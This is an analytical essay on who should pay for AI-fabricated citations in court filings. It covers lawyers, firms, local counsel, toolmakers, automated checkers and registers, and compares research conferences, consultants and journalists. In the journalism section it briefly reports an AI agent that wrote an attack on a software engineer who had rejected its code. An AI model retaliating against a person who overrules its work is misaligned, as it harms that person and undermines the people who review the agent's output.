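*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) sets a similar test. Gatekeeper liability is worthwhile only if adding it to penalties on individuals and firms deters at lower cost than the alternatives, and the article suggests that this may be hard to show for corporate wrongdoing.

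Gatekeepers can stop careless citations more easily than fraud. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that when misconduct is deliberate, gatekeeping depends heavily on how easily wrongdoers can get around honest gatekeepers. A careless lawyer isn't looking for an accomplice, so the next person in the chain can usually stop the error by looking up the cited cases.

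The cost of checking matters more. Suppose an out-of-town firm offers a local lawyer $600 to sign and file a brief. As in the earlier example, one unchecked brief in five contains a fabrication, and courts and opponents catch 90% of the fabrications, so he has an 18% chance of a penalty if he signs without checking. Checking costs him $900 in time if he has to find every case himself, or perhaps $300 if the firm sends him copies.

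| Cost of checking | Penalty | Gain if he signs unchecked | Gain if he checks and signs | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $900 | $2,500 | $150 | –$300 | Sign unchecked |
| $900 | $5,000 | –$300 | –$300 | Refuse |
| $300 | $2,500 | $150 | $300 | Check |
| $300 | $5,000 | –$300 | $300 | Check |

When checking takes a lot of work, doubling the penalty makes a careless signatory refuse the job. He could charge more instead, but some clients would then have no local lawyer. Even the smaller penalty is enough to make him check when checking takes little work.

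### Supervisors and firms

In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that Rule 11 allowed judges to punish only the individual who signed a paper, not the signer's firm. The 1993 amendments reversed this, so a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' breaches unless circumstances are exceptional.

Kraakman surveys the economic reasons for making employers pay. An employee may not have enough money for a penalty to deter him. The firm can often supervise him better than a court could, and an outsider may be unable to tell which employee made the mistake. These reasons are strong when a junior did the research, but weaker when a wealthy partner made the mistake.

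Judges divide sanctions between lawyers and their firms in very different ways. In *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026), a New York case, a junior lawyer used AI to write an argument and then denied it. According to NYSBA, her supervisor believed the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. The judge fined each lawyer $1,000 and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 for the other side's fees and costs, as Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026) reports. Five months later, an appeals court in Brooklyn fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026).

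The supervisor's role is clearest in a Pennsylvania trademark case, *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc* (2026). Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, assigned the research for a motion to a recent law graduate at her firm and asked her to double-check the citations. Anderson signed the motion without checking them herself. Two weeks later the opponent pointed out a false quotation, and on the same day the firm discovered that the graduate had used AI in two other cases without telling anyone. Anderson still did not recheck the motion before filing a reply a week later. The next day Judge Kearney listed eight defective citations.

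Anderson fired the graduate, made using AI grounds for immediate dismissal, and argued that she herself had not even been negligent. Kearney called the dismissal "a misallocation of responsibility". He fined Anderson $4,000, payable from her own money to a legal charity, and made her send his ruling to the judges and lawyers in the other two cases.

Kearney was right about the dismissal, and the new policy may make matters worse. A junior who will lose her job for using AI has a strong reason to hide it, even if she notices an error in time to correct it.

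A personal fine also stops a firm from absorbing the penalty as a business expense, as it could with the joint $5,000 fine in *Mata*. But it doesn't penalize a firm whose cheap research subscription or unmanageable workload caused the error. A Maine judge addressed the firm's practices without a fine by ordering a lawyer to take a course and create "clear procedures" at the lawyer's firm to prevent a repeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

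### Does a checking policy help?

A firm's AI policy counted against the lawyers who ignored it in *Johnson v. Dunn* and *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, but such a policy seems to protect the firm. The judge in *Johnson* sanctioned three lawyers but not their firm.

A Delaware case tested this protection more directly. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief with invented quotations in January 2026. When his opponents objected, he removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered the firm to answer alongside him. The firm had to produce its written AI policies, explain how it had communicated them, and show any exceptional circumstances that would excuse it.

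*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November Will fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

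The decision to spare the firm is debatable. A firm can usually argue that it set sensible rules and one person ignored them, but that argument is weaker when that person was running the firm's own trial of the tool. Rules also don't catch errors unless somebody applies them to each filing. A better test for leniency would be whether the firm can show that a named person opened the cited cases before filing.

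Punishing firms for every error could also discourage them from looking for errors. Kraakman describes Jennifer Arlen's finding that an employer may avoid monitoring its staff if the information could be used against it. A law firm that audits its old filings may find fabrications nobody else has noticed, and reporting them invites a sanction. Arlen and Kraakman discussed mixed rules, under which a firm always bears some of the cost of misconduct but pays more if it failed to monitor. Under such a rule for citations, a firm that finds and reports its own error might repay only what the other side spent dealing with it, while a firm that did no real checking would also pay a fine.

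### Local counsel

A lawyer who isn't admitted to a US court can usually get permission to appear in a single case, often on condition that a local lawyer takes part. That makes the local lawyer almost purely a gatekeeper. Judges often find that local lawyers broke the rules, but differ on whether those lawyers should pay.

In *Lifetime Well*, the Philadelphia lawyer Jeffrey Goldin signed Anderson's motion without reading the cases it cited. Kearney wrote that local counsel "is not a rubber stamp" but imposed no fine, because Goldin had accepted responsibility and taken a course without being ordered to. Goldin only had to send the ruling and his new AI policy to a local lawyers' association. In *Withers*, the judge fined the local lawyers and removed them from the case.

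In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge spared the local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for the errors.

Taking responsibility is a good reason for leniency, but receiving the draft late is not. A local lawyer who has no time to check can ask for an extension or refuse to sign, and a court that excuses him gives outside firms no reason to send their drafts earlier. Goldin's new arrangement deals with the cause by requiring Anderson's firm to send him every filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of all the authorities, which is the low-effort check in the table above.

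Late drafts also contributed to the errors in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in Kansas. Sandeep Seth used AI to draft a brief while his mother and aunt were in hospital, and did not verify the citations. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, never looked at the brief. David Cooper, the local lawyer, received the drafts on the day they were due, read them in full, and relied on the others for the citations. Nobody asked for more time.

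The judge found that all five living lawyers had broken Rule 11. She released one who had drafted parts of a related brief, and sanctioned the other four in proportion to their roles.

Adding signatures can weaken each signer's incentive to check. In the worked example, a $6,000 fine on one lawyer costs him $1,080 on average if he skips a $900 check, so he saves money by checking. If five lawyers share the fine equally, skipping the check costs each of them only $216 on average, and each can hope that another has done it. Fining each of the five the full amount restores the incentive, but if they all respond by checking, they spend $4,500 to find the same fakes.

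Lawyers would spend less time on checks if each filing named one of them as responsible for the citations and courts punished the others only if they ignored a warning sign. US courts do not currently allow this because they hold that a signer cannot delegate the duty to check. That rule makes sense for a supervisor, who may be the only person able to judge a junior's work, but it makes less sense for the fifth lawyer to sign a brief.

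Courts also disagree about whether the drafter or the signer should pay more. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the drafter paid three times as much as each colleague who signed without checking. Kearney describes a California case, *N.Z. v. Fenix International*, in which the drafter paid $3,000 and the co-counsel who signed paid $10,000. The drafter had hidden her use of ChatGPT, but her co-counsel had skipped its usual check of other firms' work because it knew her well. The co-counsel's higher fine is easier to defend if it had a working safeguard and chose not to use it.

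### Helpers without a licence

Judges normally hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for the work of paralegals and other unlicensed staff. Kearney lists two cases in which a paralegal or another drafting helper supplied the false citations. One lawyer paid $3,000 and had to report herself to the state bar. In the other case, the judge struck out the motion, awarded the opponent's costs and ordered a report to the bar. Will held in *Leiske* that a paralegal's check can't satisfy the lawyer's duty. The court rarely needs to sanction the helper because the firm can retrain or dismiss them.

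This works only if a lawyer is in charge. Some litigants pay a document preparer, who fills in court papers but is not allowed to give legal advice. The litigant signs the papers and faces the sanction if the citations are false, while the preparer may never appear in the case.

The power to punish a helper depends on the type of work:

| Helper | Who can act | What they can do | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
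| Paralegal or unlicensed graduate in a law firm | The employer, and the court through the signing lawyer | Retrain or dismiss; fine the lawyer | The helper can move to another firm |
| Bankruptcy petition preparer (United States) | The bankruptcy court | Fine of up to $500 for each breach, loss of the fee | Covers only bankruptcy papers |
| McKenzie friend, a lay assistant in court (England) | The judge in the case | Withdraw permission to assist | Can offer help in the next case |
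| Immigration adviser (United Kingdom) | The Immigration Advice Authority | Cancel the adviser's registration | Unregistered advisers, whom only a prosecution can reach |

US bankruptcy law is the best model for dealing with unsupervised helpers. It requires paid preparers to sign the documents and give their name and address, so the judge knows whom to question. Other courts could ask self-represented litigants to name anyone they paid to prepare a filing. If a helper supplied an invented case, the judge could then order them to return the fee, which would also compensate the litigant.

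### Toolmakers

Some of the people who filed false citations had used products sold for legal research. These products usually search a database of real cases, then have a language model write an answer from the results. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University followed a published plan to test several of them on about 200 legal questions. Demir and UNC Law Library cite the hallucination rate of 17% to 33% from that study.

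Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it, so these figures don't mean that up to a third of answers contained an invented case. The products have also changed since 2024. But a working link to a real case can make a false claim look more trustworthy.

Companies that sell legal AI mostly answer to regulators for what they advertise. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, issued in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also barred DoNotPay from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.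 The order deters exaggerated claims but has little effect on toolmakers that make none.

A toolmaker can also be accused of practising law without a licence through its product. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a company selling online bankruptcy software had done so. The software did more than type what customers dictated. It decided where to put their information and which legal exemptions to claim, and a modern chatbot does far more than that.

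In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America made the same allegation against OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. It claimed that ChatGPT had helped a former disability claimant try to reopen a case she had settled and file a stream of meritless papers. The theory is unusual because the insurer never used ChatGPT and wanted OpenAI to pay for the trouble caused by its opponent's use of it. If courts accepted this theory, opponents could recover costs that litigants can't afford, but toolmakers would have a strong reason to stop their tools from answering legal questions. That would do the most harm to people with good claims and no lawyer.

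A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, would make a chatbot's operator liable for harm from advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if the operator had notified users that they were talking to a machine. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, prevents developers and users from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not establish who was careless.

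### When the tool was sold as reliable

Two federal rulings issued two weeks apart gave this excuse very different weight. On 12 January 2026, in *Gharavi v. Google*, a California court declined to sanction a lawyer whose declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. Charlotin records that the court traced the error to Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and found the lawyer neither reckless nor in bad faith.

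On 26 January, Kearney fined Anderson in *Lifetime Well* even though the research had come from two AI products made by LexisNexis. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) quotes a description of the source as being among the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". The source's reputation did not excuse Anderson, because she had not read the cases and negligence is enough for a Rule 11 sanction in Pennsylvania's federal courts. Her delay after the warning and the number of errors also set her apart from the lawyer in *Gharavi*.

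In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a Connecticut judge held that a lawyer had abandoned his Rule 11 duties by filing fabricated citations from Descrybe.AI, a specialist legal research tool. The judge imposed a $500 sanction, according to Mealey's *Judge Imposes $500 Sanction On Lawyer For Fake Cites In Employment Case* (2025).

The excuse is even weaker when the user never compares the answer with the source. Demir notes that in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in New York in October 2026, the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A Westlaw user can normally check for such errors in the same product by clicking through to the cited case.

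*Gharavi* may be different because people use research databases to check citations. If a trusted database lists a case that does not exist, looking it up there will not reveal the mistake. A fair rule would excuse reliance on a tool only for errors that a reasonable check would have missed. A lay user deserves more leniency if the tool's advertising suggested that no check was necessary.

### Who should bear the final cost?

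When a tool's error leads to a sanction, the law could leave the whole cost with the user, divide it, or let the user recover it from the toolmaker. The table shows the average cost per unchecked filing, using the same assumptions as before, with a $6,000 sanction and a check that costs $900.

| Rule | User's cost | Toolmaker's cost | Does checking pay for the user? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User pays alone | $1,080 | $0 | Yes |
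| User and toolmaker pay half each | $540 | $540 | No |
| User recovers everything | $0 | $1,080 | No |
| User recovers only if a reasonable check would have missed the error | $1,080 for detectable errors | The cost of hidden errors | Yes |

If users bear the cost of errors, they keep their incentive to check, but the toolmaker loses only reputation and customers. That may be too little, since a toolmaker can sometimes reduce errors cheaply for everyone at once. Demir halved the wrong citations from one model by accepting its answers only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. This added about 1% to the cost, but it also sent more correct answers to a person for review.

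Dividing the sanction equally between the user and the toolmaker gives the toolmaker a reason to improve the tool but removes the user's reason to check its output. A higher sanction would restore that reason, though many lay users couldn't pay even their half. Letting the user recover the whole sanction from the toolmaker is worse, because the toolmaker would in effect insure a careless lawyer who ignored its warning.

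Limited recovery keeps both incentives, but someone would have to decide in each dispute what a reasonable check would have found. That is easy for invented cases but harder for real cases that are misdescribed, which lay people are less likely than lawyers to notice.

Large law firms and research companies could settle much of this by contract. Kraakman points out that when both sides can pay and can bargain cheaply, it matters little whom the law makes liable, because they can shift the cost between themselves. A firm could pay more for a tool whose maker accepts part of the risk. A self-represented litigant using a free chatbot can't negotiate its terms, so it matters much more whom the law makes liable.

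## How can unverified output be caught more often and sooner?

Courts can only penalize the fabricated citations that somebody finds. Catching more of them would also make smaller penalties an effective deterrent. At present, most are found when an opponent or a judge looks them up, and even then the court may respond slowly. In the Texas Court of Appeals' *Rochon Eidsvig Rochon Hafer v. JGB Collateral* (2025), the appellants cited four untraceable cases in a brief dated 16 May 2024. Their opponent pointed this out, but the court did not order copies of the cases until 10 April 2025.

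### How software checks a citation

A US case citation such as "997 F.2d 762" gives a volume of law reports and a page. A checker looks up the citation in a database and flags it if there is no case at that location or if the case there has a different name. In LawNext's *LawDroid launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a reporter uploaded the *Mata* filing to a commercial checker, which found all the invented cases in about 50 seconds.

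Catching false quotations takes more work, because the software has to open the case and search for the words. To judge whether a real case supports a claim, it has to compare the claim with the text. Clearbrief, another commercial product, scores how well each sentence matches its source, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025). Clearbrief also gives law firm partners a record of the check, which could help a firm show that someone looked at the cited cases.

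Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure how well AI models do all of this. They took 1,000 of its 1,300 short passages from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are older models' descriptions of what a case decided, and 258 of them are wrong. They tested models on 390 of the passages and gave the models access to CourtListener and the web.

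Across 390 passages, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors (its recall), but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Liu and colleagues report that 40.8% of the flags were right (its precision). They counted a flag as right if it contained the planted error or was part of it. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55.0%.

They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software. It missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms:

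| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent citations found | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong case names found | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotations found | 95% | 72% |
| Misdescribed cases found | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 53% | 4% |
| All errors found | 84% | 63% |
| Flags that were right | 41% | 76% |

Stronger models have come out since and would probably do better on quotations and misdescribed cases. They would help less with page numbers, because about a fifth of the opinions that the earlier models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbering.

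### When genuine errors are rare

About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are false (1,107 of 4,499), which is surely far more than in ordinary court filings. If the test passages had the same mix and each flag concerned a different citation, GPT-5 wrongly flagged roughly 40% of the genuine citations and Opus 4.8 about 6%. Those rates would apply to genuine citations anywhere, so the rarer the fakes, the more of the flags are false alarms:

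| Share of citations that are false | GPT-5 flags that are right | Opus 4.8 flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

A plain database lookup can also make genuine citations look fake. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of the 27,949 citations in the original briefs, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A court that treated every missing case as fake would wrongly flag about one in ten of these genuine citations. Some models make the same mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.8.

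Looking up every citation and sending only the failures to a stronger model would work better. Suppose 100 of 10,000 citations are invented. The lookup would fail to find those 100 and about 1,010 genuine ones. At its benchmark rates, Opus 4.8 would flag about 94 of the fakes and 110 of the genuine citations. Nearly half of the flagged citations would be fake, and if a brief has 18 citations, a clerk would have to check about one citation for every three briefs.

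More than half of the flagged citations would be real, so a flag should lead a person to look up the case and never trigger a penalty by itself. Some of the errors found will also be innocent, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659" in a brief written before lawyers had chatbots.

This method finds invented sources but not real ones that fail to support the claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz list several ways a real source can mislead. For example, it may be a dissent presented as binding law or come from the wrong jurisdiction. Checking for these errors automatically is cheap but unreliable. Demir tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost less than seven cents per 1,000 questions. The most cautious model picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no right answer. It also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that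 had one, so a court using it would query about a quarter of all sound citations. For now, filers and their opponents are better placed than a court's filing system to catch these errors, because they need to read the important cases anyway.

### Checking before the filing is final

No court seems to check citations automatically as filings arrive. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool, but it drafts orders and research memos for judges, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose screening papers at filing or earlier in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* They note that Los Angeles County already has AI tools, developed with Stanford, that look for defects in default judgments. Lawyers can now buy citation-checking tools. In *Dec v. Mullin*, in March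 2026, the Seventh Circuit reminded them that checking is "easier now than ever", as EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) reports.

An automatic check works best just before a filing becomes final, with the result going to the filer first. A careless person could then correct the error before the opponent or the judge spent time on it. Someone who saw the warning and cited the fake case anyway would have ignored a known risk, and the court would have proof of it. The system should let people file despite a warning, because some flagged cases will be real and blocking a filing could make someone miss a deadline.

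National Law Review's *Why AI disclosure rules do not stop hallucinated citations and what could* proposes a stricter system in which lawyers file a copy of every case they cite, and the court's software rejects any filing with a citation that has no matching copy. This check doesn't depend on how complete the court's database is, and it makes the lawyer find each case. But a chatbot can also write a fake opinion. The lawyers in *Mata* gave the court copies of eight supposed decisions, and software that only matched names might have accepted them. The rule would also create extra work for every honest filer.

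### What a signature adds

US rule-makers have so far mostly relied on the people who sign filings to check them. Several local courts in Florida made their own rules. The Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* required anyone who used generative AI to disclose it on the filing and certify that they had checked the result. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), No. SC2026-0673, replaced these local rules in June 2026. Anyone who signs a filing in Florida, with or without a lawyer's licence, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Local courts may no longer impose their own disclosure or certification requirements, but they may still warn people about the risks.

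California's Senate Bill 574, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that lawyers may not file any citation they have not personally verified, and quotes a law firm's view that this includes citations from a paralegal or an old brief. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows that legislators changed the duty from "the attorney responsible" for the filing to "an attorney responsible". One member of a team can apparently do the checking, which avoids paying several lawyers to look up the same cases. The law does not cover self-represented litigants, who account for most US cases in Charlotin's database. *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) reports that New York's new rule, Part 161, covers both lawyers and parties who plan to use AI.

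National Law Review objects that lawyers who recklessly file unverified citations already break Rule 11, so another declaration would not deter them. That criticism is fair where the existing duty is strong, but the old Texas rule was weaker. It punished a groundless filing only if the person also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone, so an honest but careless lawyer could escape punishment. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers vouch that they have verified the filing's accuracy, so a careless signer would breach the rule even without bad faith. The court published the draft in June and expected it to take effect on 1 October.

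Florida's wording is stricter still, because signers vouch for a document's general merits only to the best of their knowledge, while the new promise about citations has no such limit. A lawyer misled by an error in a trusted database, as in *Gharavi v. Google*, would technically break that promise. Judges can still decline to impose a sanction, and they should in such a case.

These rules probably won't prompt many people to check, because filers make the promise just by signing, and a careless filer may never read it. Even an explicit statement can fail, as it did in *Evans v. Robertson*. A form requiring filers to state where they found each case would be harder to complete without looking the cases up. A signature mainly helps later, because the signer can no longer plausibly claim that nobody told him to check.

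Disclosure of AI use does even less to expose errors. The people who worry about AI mistakes are probably the most likely both to disclose AI use and to have checked their work, so honest filers would attract suspicion while careless ones kept quiet. The survey of law students suggests that nearly every lawyer will soon use AI. Nearly every filing would then carry the same notice, and judges would learn little from it. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) reported that the bill sent to the governor required lawyers to disclose AI use in court documents, but Carolino's summary of the signed law lists no such duty.

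### Should opponents have to look?

Opponents already read each other's filings, and courts can award them legal fees for finding fakes. A federal court in Georgia awarded defendants $10,000 in fees over nonexistent cases in January 2026, according to Frank Unstructured's *AI sanction cases archive* (2025). Parties who miss the errors may not recover fees. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over fabricated citations but refused to award fees to the other side, which seems to have learned of the fabrications only from the court. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes this case and several like it. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, adds that a party who comments on errors others have already noted may not recover fees either.

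Repaying an opponent only for the check that finds a fake is a weak reward, because most checks find nothing. Suppose one brief in 50 contains a fake and checking a brief costs $900. An opponent who checks every brief spends $45,000 for each fake he finds and gets $900 back. If software cuts the cost of a check to $30, he spends $1,500 per fake, and an award of that size would make routine checks worthwhile. Cheaper software would therefore improve this kind of detection more than larger awards would.

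Some judges now expect lawyers to check the cases their opponents cite. In the Minnesota case *Nuvola v. Wright*, the judge was troubled that a lawyer had not done so and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense", but she did not think his conduct deserved a sanction. Federal judges in Texas and Mississippi made similar remarks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) quotes New York appeal judges who reprimanded two opposing lawyers at a hearing, although less harshly than the lawyer who had filed the false citations. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) concludes that lawyers do not yet have a formal duty to check an opponent's citations, and that Rule 11 would not support sanctions unless the lawyer repeated the fake cases in a signed response.

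The harshest result so far came in a California dispute over custody of a dog. One lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter, and the opposing lawyer then put them into a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. ABA Journal reports that the appeals court refused to let the opposing lawyer's client complain about them. This seems fair to that lawyer, who had presented the fakes to the court herself, but hard on her client.

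A general duty to check an opponent's citations would make people pay for mistakes they did not make. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that even with software, someone has to study each reported error to make sure it isn't a typo, at the client's expense. A company can absorb that expense, but a tenant who pays a lawyer by the hour may not be able to. A self-represented opponent may have no subscription database and no legal fees to recover. Courts would do better to reward parties who find fake citations, including for their own time, without punishing those who miss them. Automatic checks at filing would protect people who can't afford to do their own.

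### A shared record of past sanctions

A judge who finds a fake citation needs to know whether the filer has done it before. According to UNC Law Library, the two big legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, have made this easier by putting a warning above decisions that discuss suspected AI hallucinations. By early June 2026, Westlaw had labelled 797 such decisions and Lexis 889, while Charlotin listed 1,058 in the United States. The labels help a judge find these decisions, but the judge still has to search them for the filer's name, and lapses that a court dealt with informally don't appear.

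Even a complete register of sanctions orders could come too late. Kathleen Wilson filed more invented cases in Louisiana before the Mississippi court had sanctioned her, so a register would have helped the Louisiana court only if it had included her case as soon as she admitted the citations were fake. It could do this fairly by recording facts rather than accusations, such as which citations a judge had confirmed did not exist and how the lawyer explained them, with the penalty added later. Entries would need updating after appeals, since a reviewing judge can change a sanction, as happened in *Mavy*.

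A register of lapses would intrude little on lawyers' privacy, because courts usually publish sanctions orders and a licence number identifies the right person. Entries should expire after a few years, as Queensland counts licence points over three years, so that one early lapse does not stay on a lawyer's record for a whole career. A register could discourage candour if admitting a mistake created an entry. Courts could avoid this by letting only judges see errors that lawyers had promptly withdrawn.

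The case for listing self-represented litigants is much weaker. Most never come back to court, so the register would rarely be useful. People can share a name, and a wrong match could lead a court to fine a first-time litigant as a repeat offender. A public list could also harm people looking for a job or a home. If courts want a record of lay litigants, only court staff should have access to it.

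Judges could consult the register when choosing a penalty or deciding whose filings to check more closely. They should not use it to judge the merits of a new case, since a person with a bad record may still have a good claim.

### Free access to case law

All of these methods would work better if everyone could look up every case. US court opinions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' own system charges by the page and that commercial services can charge up to $100 a query. CourtListener doesn't show whether a later court has overruled a case.

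Canada has a free database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could expect a litigant to check a case with "a simple search on CanLII". If US coverage were as complete, failing to find a case would be strong evidence that it was fake, and the 1,010 false leads in the example above would almost disappear. But CanLII does not allow AI agents automated access, which prevents independent developers from building free checkers on it.

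Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising sanctions without improving access, self-represented litigants may give up on AI altogether, while professionals go on using it with tools to check it. Free access to those tools would make it fairer to punish lay people who don't check, but it won't make anyone use them. The Canadian lawyers in *Zhang v. Chen* and *Ko v. Li* could have searched CanLII for their invented cases for free.

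## Are other professionals punished for unverified AI output?

Lawyers get caught partly because an opponent reads everything they file. A scientific paper, a consultant's report or a news story has no opposing side, and its author usually has no licence to lose. Any penalty for passing on an invented source has to come from whoever published the work, paid for it or employs the author.

### Researchers

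Machine-learning conferences now check references more systematically than any court seems to. ICLR, one of the largest, rejected every paper submitted for 2026 in which its organisers confirmed a hallucinated reference. At least three people looked at each paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal (ICLR, 2026).

The organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, rechecked papers they had already accepted for 2026. Software flagged suspicious references in the final versions, and experts confirmed which sources did not exist. The organisers then threw out more than 100 papers, whether a person or a model had invented the reference. Reviewers had caught many other fake references earlier, but ordinary reading by experts evidently misses a lot.

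Not everyone agrees on the penalty. An independent analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another large conference, in 2025. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, asks whether the organisers should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and how much one fake reference reveals about the rest of a paper. An invented case usually leaves a legal argument without support, while the results of an experiment rarely depend on the bibliography. But readers can't rerun most experiments, and a fake reference shows that the authors left at least one thing unchecked. Rejection before publication seems fair to me, because the authors can fix the paper and submit it elsewhere, much as a lawyer whose brief is struck out may be allowed to file a corrected one.

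The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, threatens a heavier penalty. Its moderators can suspend authors for a year over a single paper if they have "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. Examples include citations to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). After the suspension, authors must get their papers accepted elsewhere before posting them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That condition may be worse than the suspension for people who use arXiv to publish quickly.

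This rule skips the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid. Requiring overwhelming evidence protects authors from false accusations, but the most obvious errors aren't always the worst. A leftover note in an otherwise sound paper is easy to spot, while a real study cited for something it never found will pass unnoticed. A paper can also have a dozen authors, so banning all of them would raise the same problem as fining five lawyers who signed one brief.

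Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). If they are right, few offenders will face arXiv's severe penalty, while offenders at ICLR and ACL are much more likely to face a milder one. The speeding studies suggest that the conferences' approach will deter more, but the policies are too new to show whether it does.

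### Consultants

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the country's welfare system. A researcher noticed that it cited academic papers that did not exist and quoted words a federal court had never written, according to Fortune (2025). Letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, list further errors, including three places where Deloitte gave a well-known welfare case the reference number of an unrelated migration case. A deputy secretary demanded a "personal assurance" that the final version would be correct.

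Deloitte admitted in the revised report that it had used an AI system, but said the corrections did not affect its findings. It refunded just over A$97,000 (about US$63,000) of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The refund was 22% of the fee and more than thirty times the median fine in the lawyers' cases that Rodriguez collected, but it was tiny for a firm that planned to invest $3 billion in generative AI by 2030 (Paoli, 2025).

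A refund can still make checking worthwhile, because checking references is cheap compared with the fee. If checking would have taken A$5,000 of staff time, the refund alone would justify it if an unchecked report had more than a 5% chance of leading to the same refund, and bad publicity lowers that threshold. Clients can't count on publicity to bring a refund, though. When Fortune reported in November 2025 that a second Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, contained fabricated research, there was no public information about a refund.

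### Journalists

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had written an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected its code. The editors retracted the story two days later because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. The site later fired the reporter, Benj Edwards, who covered AI, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Ars Technica's retraction notice, *Editor’s Note* (2026), said the quotations breached the site's written policy and that a review of recent work had found no other problems.

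Few lawyers have lost their livelihood over a single filing if they didn't lie about it. A news site has reasons to be stricter, since an invented quotation attributes to a living person words they never said, and there is no judge to catch it. But a dismissal also lets an employer treat the failure as one person's fault. Ars Technica's policy, like those of some law firms, didn't ensure that anyone checked the AI output.

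Not all employers react this strongly. Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes a European journalist who apologised for publishing AI-generated quotations, including some attributed to the author of the *Review* article. A Dutch freelancer had spotted them, so detection again depended on an outsider who happened to look.

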